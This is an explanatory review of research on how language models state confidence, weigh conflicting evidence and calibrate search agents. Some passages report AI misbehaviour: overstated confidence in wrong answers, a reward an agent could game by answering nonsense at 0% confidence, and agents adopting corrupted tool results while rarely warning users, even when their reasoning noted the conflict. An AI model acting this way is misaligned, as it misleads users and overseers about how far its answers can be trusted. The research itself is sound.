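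Instruction tuning usually includes preference training, in which developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2025 work by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models often favored confident answers whether or not they were correct. An assistant trained on such scores learns to sound sure. The before-and-after comparison covers all of instruction tuning, though, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from preference training.

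Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models' stated confidence was also worse calibrated, while Terranova and colleagues found that tuning improved calibration. The results may differ because the first study had models rate all four options, while the second had them rate only the answer they had chosen.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model gives an answer a higher chance of being correct when it appears as the model's own. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn of a chat or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The table shows the increase in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

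| How the model gave its confidence | Six open models, average | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The gap was largest for phrases, the form closest to ordinary conversation. If models flattered their users, the result would probably be the opposite. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats the fact that it produced an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

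One proposed remedy is to paste the model's answer into a user's message before asking for a confidence rating. This improved calibration, but the size of the gain depends on the test. Three of the four options in each question were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have helped. In normal use, a model rates only the answer it chose, and these models chose correctly 58% to 83% of the time. The effect still appeared on open-ended versions of the questions, where confidence was 7.5 to 19.6 points higher for a model's own answers.

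Even with the remedy, the models remained overconfident. Their ratings of the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on how the model gave its confidence, they added up to 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

### Training models to hedge

If a model's internal signal is better than its stated confidence, developers can try to train the model to report that signal. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The researchers sample ten answers to each question from the model. For each answer, they measure the share of the others that are compatible with it. A fixed table converts that share into a hedge, so that 55% to 70% becomes "likely" and anything above 90% becomes "certain". Another language model adds the hedge to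 the answer, and the researchers then train the original model on its own hedged answers.

The researchers scored faithfulness, meaning how closely the certainty of the wording matches this internal agreement. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the agreement. Three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training. Prompting them to hedge raised the scores only to 0.55–0.59, while training raised them to 0.71–0.79. The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three sets of questions.

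The trained sentences can still mislead. On 932 hard questions, that model called 34% of its own answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it produced "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." The hedge reflects how much the sampled answers varied, but a reader will take the sentence as a denial that Michell was the director, so "I don't know" would be more honest. A model can also learn to call a wrong answer certain if it gives that same answer ten times. GPT-5 judged the wording, so the experiment doesn't show how people would read it.

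A second approach edits the model's answers without changing the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds and correct that number using questions with known answers. They then look up hedges whose confidence values match the corrected number and have a language model rewrite the answer with them. Calibration improved by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used for the correction. Language models also assigned the hedges their values, and the models that Petridis and colleagues tested gave many hedges higher values than people do. Using readers' ratings instead would be an obvious improvement.

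### Rewards for calibrated confidence

The third approach changes what training rewards. In reinforcement learning a model tries many answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. One common reward for a stated confidence c is

$$R = z-(c-z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01. If the model is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.24 for stating 60%. Honesty pays best. Researchers have tried calibration rewards on search agents as well as on models that answer unaided.

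Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show why such rewards achieve less than they should. Before this training, three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries, and the push towards each confidence value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

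where π_i is the probability that the model states value i, u_i is the average reward for doing so and J is the average reward over all values. If a model states "30%" once in a hundred answers, the push towards it is multiplied by 0.01, however good the advice. After training with the reward above, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

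Wang and colleagues therefore added a preparatory training stage. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence to the average of the question's success rate and the answer's own correctness, scored as 1 or 0. If 40 of the 50 answers were right, the right ones got a target of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.4. The model then trained on equal numbers of examples at every target value, so it had practice stating low confidence before training with the reward began. All the answers were used to teach it confidence, but only the correct ones were used to teach it reasoning.

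The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The training questions were all mathematical.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Preparation, then reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Outside mathematics, the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than before, so a user with a history question would still get only a weak sign of which answers to doubt. Another of the five reward methods left the ECE on other subjects at 0.48, about where it had started, until the researchers added the preparatory stage. The preparatory stage without the reward lowered the AUROC on other subjects to 0.61.

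Restricting the prepared model to words reduced the benefit. Its AUROC in mathematics was 0.80 when it could state only "low", "medium" or "high", and 0.86 when it could state any whole percentage. This is one more reason to have the model produce a percentage and let code add the phrase.

### Guessing instead of declining to answer

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 factual questions from six fields. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

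Artificial Analysis (2025) says earlier tests encouraged guessing because they gave credit for correct answers and deducted nothing for wrong ones. On such a test, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. If the test deducts a point for each wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average.

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to answer difficult questions incorrectly than correctly. The best newer models do better. In one of its later rankings, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly and at most 33% incorrectly.

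A low guessing rate does not show that a model knows much. The lowest rate in that ranking, 1%, belonged to the very small model MiniCPM5-1B, and none of the three most accurate entries was among the three with the lowest rates. The rate also does not give the chance that a particular answer is wrong. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the other 40, so that 20 of its 80 answers (25%) are wrong. A second model answers 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on a quarter of the other 80, so that 20 of its 40 answers (50%) are wrong. The second model has half the guessing rate of the first, but its answers are twice as likely to be wrong.

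## Sensor readings and user statements weighed by a language model

Many applications give a language model evidence from several sources and rely on it to resolve any conflicts between them. For example, a smartwatch's motion readings may indicate that its wearer is walking, but the wearer types that they are sitting at a desk. If an app puts both into one prompt, the model will produce an answer even if nobody has decided how much weight each source should get.

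### Weights that an engineer sets and weights that nobody sets

In explicit fusion, an engineer decides how much weight to give each source. Suppose the wearer is either walking or sitting, the watch is right nine times in ten, wearers are right three times in four, and their errors are independent. Starting from even odds, a watch reading of "walking" multiplies the odds of walking by 9 and the wearer's statement of "sitting" divides them by 3, giving odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. If wearers turn out to be right 19 times in 20, the engineer replaces the 3 with 19, and the probability of walking drops to 0.32.

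A prompt contains no such weights, so how far each source moves the answer depends on what the model learned in training, and it can change with the prompt's wording or layout. In May 2026, Zhang, Qin and Chen measured this influence in four open models of 4 to 35 billion parameters for their paper *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*. They wrote 252 conflicts in which the sensor data supported one of four answers and the user's statement supported another. The total of 576 in their abstract counts the 144 activity-recognition conflicts once for each model. The sensor data was always right by design, and each model answered with a single letter.

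The data came in three formats. For activity recognition (working out what a person is doing from motion sensors), the prompt listed 14 statistics such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801". Two of the four datasets used this format. For the smart home, the prompt gave a log of sensor events with room names. For health, it gave labeled measurements beside the person's usual values, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a baseline of 65.

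The table shows how often each model chose the user's answer and the sensor's answer. In the remaining cases it chose neither.

| Model | Activity: user | Activity: sensor | Smart home: user | Smart home: sensor | Health: user | Health: sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 15% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 1% | 83% | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| GLM-4 9B | 100% | 0% | 92% | 8% | 0% | 25% |
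| Qwen3 35B | 99% | 0% | 63% | 38% | 10% | 52% |

On activity recognition, the models chose the user's answer in 90% to 100% of conflicts. (The paper's text gives the lower end as 88.8%, but in its results that figure is the gap between the user's share and the sensor's.) On the health questions, the preference for the user disappeared, but not all the models followed the sensors. Llama chose neither answer in 83% of the health conflicts, and GLM-4 chose the sensor's answer only as often as random guessing would.

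A wearer who types "sitting" and gets "sitting" back from an app with a motion sensor will probably assume the sensor agrees. The answer adds no evidence, just as the camera in the drone example added none when it copied the radar's label. The experiment involved no users and recorded only letters, so it can't show how often a written reply would have mentioned the disagreement.

### Why the readings barely moved the answer

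Just before answering, a model represents the prompt as a list of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, and uses that list to compute a score for each answer letter. At most four directions of change in the list affect the four scores. Zhang, Qin and Chen ran each question with no evidence, with the motion sensor data alone, with the user's statement alone and with both, and compared the lists. The sensor data changed the list, but mostly in directions that don't affect the scores. One likely reason is that models split a value such as 0.2801 into fragments, which obscures its size.

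Their first audit measure, the context integration ratio, captures this:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{\lVert \delta_{\text{answer}} \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

δ is the change that a piece of evidence makes to the list, excluding any overall rescaling, which the model cancels. δ_answer is the part of that change that affects the answer scores, and the bars denote length. On activity recognition, the ratio was 0.03 to 0.08 for the sensor data and 0.07 to 0.17 for the user's statement. A random change would give a ratio of about 0.03 in a model whose list has 4,096 numbers.

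This ratio doesn't show which answer the evidence favors, so the second measure, the authority alignment index, compares the two pushes:

$$\mathrm{AAI} = \frac{F_s - F_u}{|F_s| + |F_u|}$$

F_s is how much the sensor data alone raises the correct answer's score relative to the user's answer, and F_u is how much the user's statement alone raises the user's answer's score relative to the correct answer. If F_s is 1 and F_u is 9, the index is −0.8. The average index on activity recognition was −0.805.

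Both measures require access to the model's internals, and neither can replace counting the model's answers. For Qwen3 4B, the index was nearly the same for smart home (−0.21) and health (−0.22), yet the model followed the user in 90% of the smart home conflicts and 15% of the health conflicts. The index doesn't account for which answer the model favored before it received any evidence, or for any interaction between the two sources.

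The researchers also shifted the list directly towards the correct answer. This corrected 80.2% of the wrong answers, while random shifts of the same size corrected none in 802 attempts. The result confirms that these directions control the answer, but it doesn't show that the number format kept the sensor data from moving the list along them. Shifting the list also can't serve as a repair, because the experimenter has to know the correct answer first.

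### Prudence, or data the model cannot use

Zhang, Qin and Chen say that the sensor data was correct in every case and that they were testing whether the models could use it at all. The models stopped favoring the user when the data came as labeled health measurements. Zhang, Qin and Chen take this as evidence against the explanation that the models were being sensibly cautious because real sensors drift, lose calibration and raise false alarms. They argue that a model that distrusted sensors would do so in any format.

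The reply is partly convincing, since nothing suggests that the models were weighing reliability. But the health questions differed from the activity questions in subject as well as format, and the researchers call that comparison suggestive. Putting the same motion data into words is a better test. On the larger activity set, this raised accuracy from 1% to 15% for Llama and from 0% to 5% for Qwen3 4B, both still below the 25% expected from guessing.

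A simpler explanation is that the models couldn't interpret the numbers. Two of them, Qwen3 4B and Llama, were right in only 28.6% to 40.5% of cases across all the datasets when given the sensor data without a user statement. A reading that a model can't interpret has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that model, so the model should rely on any user statement that is more often true than false, as most people shown the same 14 statistics probably would.

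The experiment never varied sensor reliability, so it can't show whether the models would have responded to it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) varied the stated accuracy of a source that gave hints on four-option questions. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the hinted answer by about 360. It multiplied them by 4.3 in a Qwen model and 1.5 in a Gemma model. Both models also moved towards the hint when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing.

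The results may not carry over to larger models. Even the 35-billion-parameter model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, and all four models had to answer immediately. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) describes an earlier system, HARGPT, in which language models that reasoned step by step classified raw motion data more accurately than conventional classifiers. When Zhang, Qin and Chen asked two of their models to reason step by step about the activity conflicts, accuracy reached only 4% to 13%.

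Giving the readings a separate input channel may not stop a model from favoring text either. *When Language Overrules* (2025) examined ChatTS-14B, a model that takes in time series separately from text. In the last two layers, 92% of the model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier parts of its input) went to text, which made up about two thirds of the input. However, attention is only a rough guide to how much each part of the input influences the output.

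### What the correction achieved

Zhang, Qin and Chen also tried to correct the models by changing their internal activity. Their method runs a model on the same question twice, once with all the evidence and once with none, then blends the internal activity from the two runs at selected layers. In the two models they tested, accuracy on activity recognition rose from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%, which is about as accurate as guessing. The method stopped the models from following the user, but there is little evidence that it made them follow the sensor.

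When there was no user statement to resist, the method lowered accuracy from 28.6–40.5% to 23.0–29.0%. Its second run also nearly doubled the response time. The researchers present the method as a proof of concept.

Their broader advice is sounder. They want designers to choose openly which source has priority, for example the heart-rate sensor for an irregular heartbeat and the patient for pain. The simplest way is to weigh the sources outside the prompt. An ordinary classifier can turn the motion data into "walking, 0.9", and a few lines of code can combine that with the user's statement.

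### Reports that share a source

A model that can use every number in a prompt must also determine how much of the evidence is new. In November 2026 Shao and colleagues tested this with six reports per prompt, three from each of two sources. The prompt gave the accuracy of a single report, again 65%, and the correlation between reports from the same source, so the exact probability could be calculated from the prompt alone.

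Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Some other models counted copies as new evidence. Three pure copies from one source, which should count as one report, counted as 2.9 reports for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.4 for Qwen2.5 32B and 5.5 for Gemma 3 27B. With even starting odds, these weights would give probabilities of 0.86, 0.89 and 0.97 instead of 0.65. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, and more than half of its answers repeated the starting probability.

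The two accurate models ran with reasoning switched on, while Haiku and Luna ran with it off, so model quality may not explain the gap. In an exploratory rerun, the researchers told Haiku not to show its reasoning, and its near-exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

Instructing the models to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies and hurt it when they were independent. The instruction could not help Opus or Sol, and with independent reports it made their expected Brier score worse by 0.044, a third of the 0.133 that even a perfect forecaster would expect. A milder note, which warned against both over-counting and under-counting, did almost no harm but usually helped little.

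Few real prompts state a correlation. Opus and Sol both matched the exact probability in all 998 cases when the prompt gave figures for dependence. When it gave only a verbal level, Opus matched in 319 cases and Sol in 435. This drop isn't a failure of reasoning, because nobody could calculate an exact answer from a verbal level, so the upstream system has to supply the figure.

### Recognizing the better source without following it

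A prompt can also include a record of how often each source has been right. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether 13 models use such a record. In their scenarios, two sources disagreed, and one had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports while the other had been right in four of eight. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate query, which source's version of events it supported. Then they swapped the records and asked again.

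If only two versions are possible and the records are taken at face value, Bayes' rule gives odds of 7 to 1 in favor of the better source. A model that weighs the records should therefore switch to the other source whenever the records are swapped. The last column shows by how many percentage points the swap moved the model's choices.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
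|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

All six models correctly identified the better source, but Qwen3.8 27B never acted on it, so a designer can't test for this problem by asking a model which source is more reliable. A model's result on one test also doesn't predict its result on another. GPT-5.4 almost ignored the records, yet its choices moved by 70 points depending on whether two reports came from separate observations or from the same one. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by only 1 point in that test, but by 42 in a simpler one.

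Some models responded to details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the reports. Qwen3.5 27B's choices shifted by 44 points towards whichever report came second in the prompt. *Same evidence, different judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in models that take images or speech, which relied more on an image or recording when it came after a conflicting text than when it came before. Tests of how a model weighs a sensor against a user should therefore run every conflict in both orders.

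Restating the relevant facts in plain prose can help. When Zhang, Jiang and Lu did this, the effect of the records on Qwen3.5 27B rose from 1 to 26 points. Organizing the same facts by source made little difference, but adding a rule for weighing the evidence raised the effect to 64 points. For a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout. The tests covered only three Qwen models. Shao and colleagues' results also show that a badly chosen rule can make a good model worse.

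A conflict can also appear in a model's reasoning but not in its answer to the user. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave models corrupted results from a search tool and a code tool. The models relied too readily on a machine, the reverse of the smartwatch case. Only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a corrupted result warned the user. Yet for two Qwen models, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in at least 88% of such runs with the code tool.

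### Language as one input to a robot's map

A language model can also supply one input to an explicit formula that does the weighing. *Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) describes a robot that looks for an object after its owner says something like "I left my backpack on the table." A language model turns the sentence into probabilities for each location, allowing for doubt about which table the owner means and where on it the backpack lies. The program divides the space into small cubes and, for each cube, adds the logarithm of the probability derived from the sentence to that of the camera evidence.

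This formula gives the user's sentence more weight when the language model's prediction is more certain. General-purpose models' predictions were far too certain. Even when the researchers told one model which table was meant, its root-mean-square error was about five times the predicted size in familiar scenes and more than seven times in new ones.

The table shows 44 simulated runs in which the camera saw the target at some point. Information gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability at the true location to the probability a uniform guess would give it, so a negative value is worse than a uniform guess. A miss is a run that ended with less probability on the target than a uniform guess would give it.

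| Source of the language prediction | Information gain | Average probability on target | Distance from best guess to target | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, camera only | −0.60 | 0.6% | 5.52 m | 80% |
| Language model, whole prediction at once | −6.22 | 9.5% | 2.35 m | 52% |
| Language model, candidate places first | −1.85 | 13.0% | 2.25 m | 39% |
| Vision-language model | −2.26 | 4.6% | 2.45 m | 50% |
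| Model trained to give calibrated predictions | 3.77 | 22.3% | 1.41 m | 5% |

The robot scored lower on information gain with each of the three general-purpose models than with the camera alone, and Naveen and colleagues conclude that it should have ignored the models. But only the first model's score is lower by clearly more than the margin of error, and the robot did better with language on every other measure. In ten further runs where the camera never saw the target, all three models beat the camera alone on information gain as well.

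The measures disagree because a logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero. Suppose that, using the camera alone, a robot assigns the right place a probability of 1% in each of two runs. With language added, it assigns 30% in one run and 0.001% in the other. The average probability rises to 15%, but the average logarithm falls to the equivalent of 0.17%. The overconfident sentences would help a robot that drives to its best guess and keeps looking, but a robot that crosses off places with almost no probability might never search the right one.

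With calibrated predictions, the specially trained model avoided this trade-off and did best on every measure. Widening all of a general-purpose model's predictions by one fixed factor removed most of its overconfidence in familiar scenes but left more of it in new ones, and did not make its guesses more accurate. The formula also has a weakness: it treats every sentence as independent evidence, so an owner who says twice that the backpack is on the table is counted as two separate sources.

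## Search agents that grow more confident after retrieving

A search agent collects its own evidence, unlike a model that receives a smartwatch's readings and its wearer's statement in a prompt put together by an app. The agent's language model writes a query, reads the passages that a search engine returns, perhaps searches again, and then answers. Good passages should make it more confident and useless ones less so. But Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that a search agent became more confident after searching, even on questions it still got wrong.

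### Confidence in wrong answers

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three settings. In the first, it answered from memory. In the second, a prompt told it how to use a tool. In the third, it had also learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, for mathematics.

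Their measure is the mean confidence on incorrect predictions (MCIP):

$$\mathrm{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} c_i$$

D is the set of questions that the model got wrong in all three settings, and c_i is its stated confidence in its answer to question i. Because the questions are the same in each setting, a change in average confidence can't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong.

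| Questions | Tool | MCIP: no tool | MCIP: prompted | MCIP: trained | Accuracy: no tool | Accuracy: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 15.5% | 43.1% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 18.7% | 27.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 15.7% | 19.8% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 63.4% | 77.0% |

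The trained search agent's confidence in its wrong answers was about 95%. Code lowered the model's confidence in its mistakes, but only to about 87–89%.

Search made the agent surer of its mistakes, which matters to a reader trying to spot them, but it didn't clearly make calibration worse overall. Xuan and colleagues describe a marked deterioration in calibration, but MCIP ignores correct answers and can rise while calibration improves. On Natural Questions, the model without a tool was right 15.5% of the time. If it was at least as sure of its other answers as of those in D, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 72 points or more. The trained agent's expected calibration error (ECE) on the same questions was smaller, at 0.53, because accuracy had risen much more than confidence. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives a gap of at least 67 points before search, and the ECE afterward was 0.70.

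The code agent wasn't well calibrated either. Its ECE on AIME 2024 was 0.69, higher than the search agent's on Natural Questions.

### Why searching might raise confidence

Xuan and colleagues propose that the difference comes from feedback. Faulty code often stops with an error message, which gives the model evidence of a mistake. A search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. Because the passages share words with the query, the model may treat them as support when they aren't. It may also become more confident simply because it has searched. Code gives only partial protection, since a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing.

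This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. The search and code tests also differed in subject, training method and starting confidence, and a model that starts at 97% has little room to go up. A direct test would give the same questions to a search engine that sometimes returns nothing, or hide the error messages from the code agent.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests another cause, which is that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. That could contribute to overconfidence in any agent, but it doesn't explain why code and search moved confidence in opposite directions. *DualStake* (2026) describes a search agent that states its confidence after each retrieval and again after writing the answer, which helps show when confidence rises. If confidence is already high before the agent answers, the retrieved passages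 are the more likely cause.

The effect of search varies. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, it helped with questions on the economy and sports but was often neutral or harmful in politics and science. The paper also cites 2025 work by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions. Poor calibration with retrieved text has also been found in a model other than the small Qwen model. *NOVA* (2026) gave passages to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found average calibration errors above 0.4. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.61 in five set-ups, so the stated confidence was little help in finding the errors.

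Overconfidence can also end a search too early. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) mentions an agent, BrowseConf, that uses its stated confidence to decide whether to try again. Such an agent will not try again if it states 95% confidence in a wrong answer.

### A reward that separates right from wrong

Xuan and colleagues tried to correct the problem through training. They started from the reward already used for models without tools, with a weight λ on the penalty:

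$$R = z - \lambda(c-z)^2$$

As before, c is the stated confidence, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With λ = 1, which gives the plain Brier reward, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer at zero confidence.

An agent can therefore avoid any loss by writing nonsense and stating 0%. An honest agent still gains a little by trying. If it has a 20% chance of being right and says so, it earns 0.04 on average. An overconfident agent that has the same chance but states 90% loses 0.45 on average, so it does better by giving up.

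The margin-separated reward removes this overlap:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1+\beta_1\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta_2\,c^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer now earns at least 1, even at zero confidence, and a wrong one earns at most 0. With both weights set to 1, the honest agent with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.24 on average instead of 0.04.

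When both weights equal β, the new formula is the Brier version with λ = β/(1 + β), multiplied by 1 + β. Rewards for right and wrong answers stay separate because the penalty counts for less than correctness, and the researchers also tested this directly with λ = 1/3. Unequal weights would reward agents for misstating their confidence. If β₁ were twice β₂, an agent with a 50% chance of being right would score highest by stating 67%.

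The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B. SimpleQA-Verified is a set of 1,000 factual questions from outside the training data.

| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA-Verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 34.8% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 | 21.2% | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 35.8% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
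| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 36.6% | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The plain Brier reward produced the best calibration and discrimination but halved accuracy on Natural Questions. Its scores on that dataset are consistent with an agent that states only 0% or 100% confidence. Out of 100 questions, such an agent would give 22 right answers and 9 wrong ones at 100%, and 69 wrong ones at 0%. The excellent AUROC would then come largely from the wrong answers given at 0%.

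Across three models and three sets of questions, the margin-separated reward cut the ECE by 23% to 69% and lowered accuracy by no more than 0.7 percentage points. The error is still large, at about 30 points on Natural Questions for the smallest model.

Correcting the numbers afterwards takes less compute than training. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) fits a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy on questions with known answers. On one dataset, this reduced the ECE from 0.618 to 0.029 for confidence stated before retrieval. Xuan and colleagues compared their training only with a fixed correction not fitted to the data, so they haven't shown that training calibrates better than a fitted curve. Their training did improve discrimination, though, and a curve can't rank right answers above wrong ones that had the same or higher confidence.

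Better search also helps. With live web results instead of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the agent trained only for correctness answered 76% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly, up from 35%. Its average confidence therefore can't exceed its accuracy by more than 24 points.

These tests used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and questions with short answers. They don't show how large the effect is in the much bigger agents that most people use, or in long reports.

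### What a query or a passage leaves out

Information about an agent's confidence can also be lost between steps. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that each step passes on its output, such as a query, a passage or a tool call, without the doubt behind it. Suppose an agent is choosing among three queries. In one run it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the first query both times. The search engine receives identical text, so nothing computed from that text can distinguish the firm choice from the near-tie. Jin and colleagues made the same kind of argument about predictions that are identical whether they come from one camera image or two.

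One of the paper's invented examples shows how this could reach a reader. Someone asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent passes on only that Zimmer composed it and was born in Germany, so the next component receives no indication that the question was ambiguous.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how often near-ties occur or how often they lead to errors. To test whether the lost doubt can be recovered, Shi and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answer HotpotQA questions 20 times each, using live web search. They grouped the answers by meaning and labeled a question uncertain if its answers varied widely. Then they measured how well a simple predictor could identify the uncertain questions from what the model passed on.

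| What the model passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal activity | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. About 79% of the questions were uncertain by the researchers' strict cutoff. If the predictor's labels used that cutoff, calling every question uncertain would match the accuracy in the third row. The AUROC isn't inflated by this imbalance, and it shows that the answer alone revealed little of the uncertainty.

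Shi and colleagues argue from this that a single score compresses doubt too much, and that agents should pass on part of their internal activity. The experiment supports the first claim only weakly. The target was based on how much the 20 answers varied, and one number can summarize that almost perfectly. The score may therefore have failed because it was a bad score, rather than because it was a single number. "Uncertain" also meant that the answers varied, not that they were wrong.

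The predictor only labeled questions, so the comparison doesn't show that another component would have searched again or asked the user to clarify. People can't read a model's internal activity, so the more useful result for an interface is that a description in words conveyed more of the doubt than the score did.

Passing on an agent's stated confidence helps only if that confidence is informative. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a run, which is when a user is most likely to see the result.

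### Readers given passages, an explanation or both

AI search engines usually give an answer with links to its sources. Reading the sources is slower than reading the answer, but an early experiment suggests that it protects people from some of the model's mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check, and half of the 20 were false.

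One group read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim, and another read an explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. The two groups therefore saw nearly the same content with and without the language layer, except that the explanation also gave a verdict.

| What readers saw | Correct judgments when ChatGPT was right | Correct judgments when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
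| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't clearly help, because with 16 people per group, the difference between 35% and 43% could be chance. People given both spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, slightly longer than the passages-only group, so they probably read the passages. People given only the explanation spent one minute.

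Explaining both sides reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but it cost readers much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right.

Overall, the explanation and the passages led to almost the same accuracy, 74% and 73%. By the rates in the table, the explanation is better on average only if it is right more than about 70% of the time, and ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. A more accurate model would make the explanation the better choice for most questions, but its remaining mistakes would be no easier to notice.

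### Citations that few readers open

Links let readers check an answer, but they also raise trust among readers who don't use them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got links that a search engine had found for the answer, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five.

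Participants checked the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%, even though checking only required moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. They had less trust in the answers they checked than in the others. Checking may have lowered their trust, but people who already doubted an answer also had more reason to check it.

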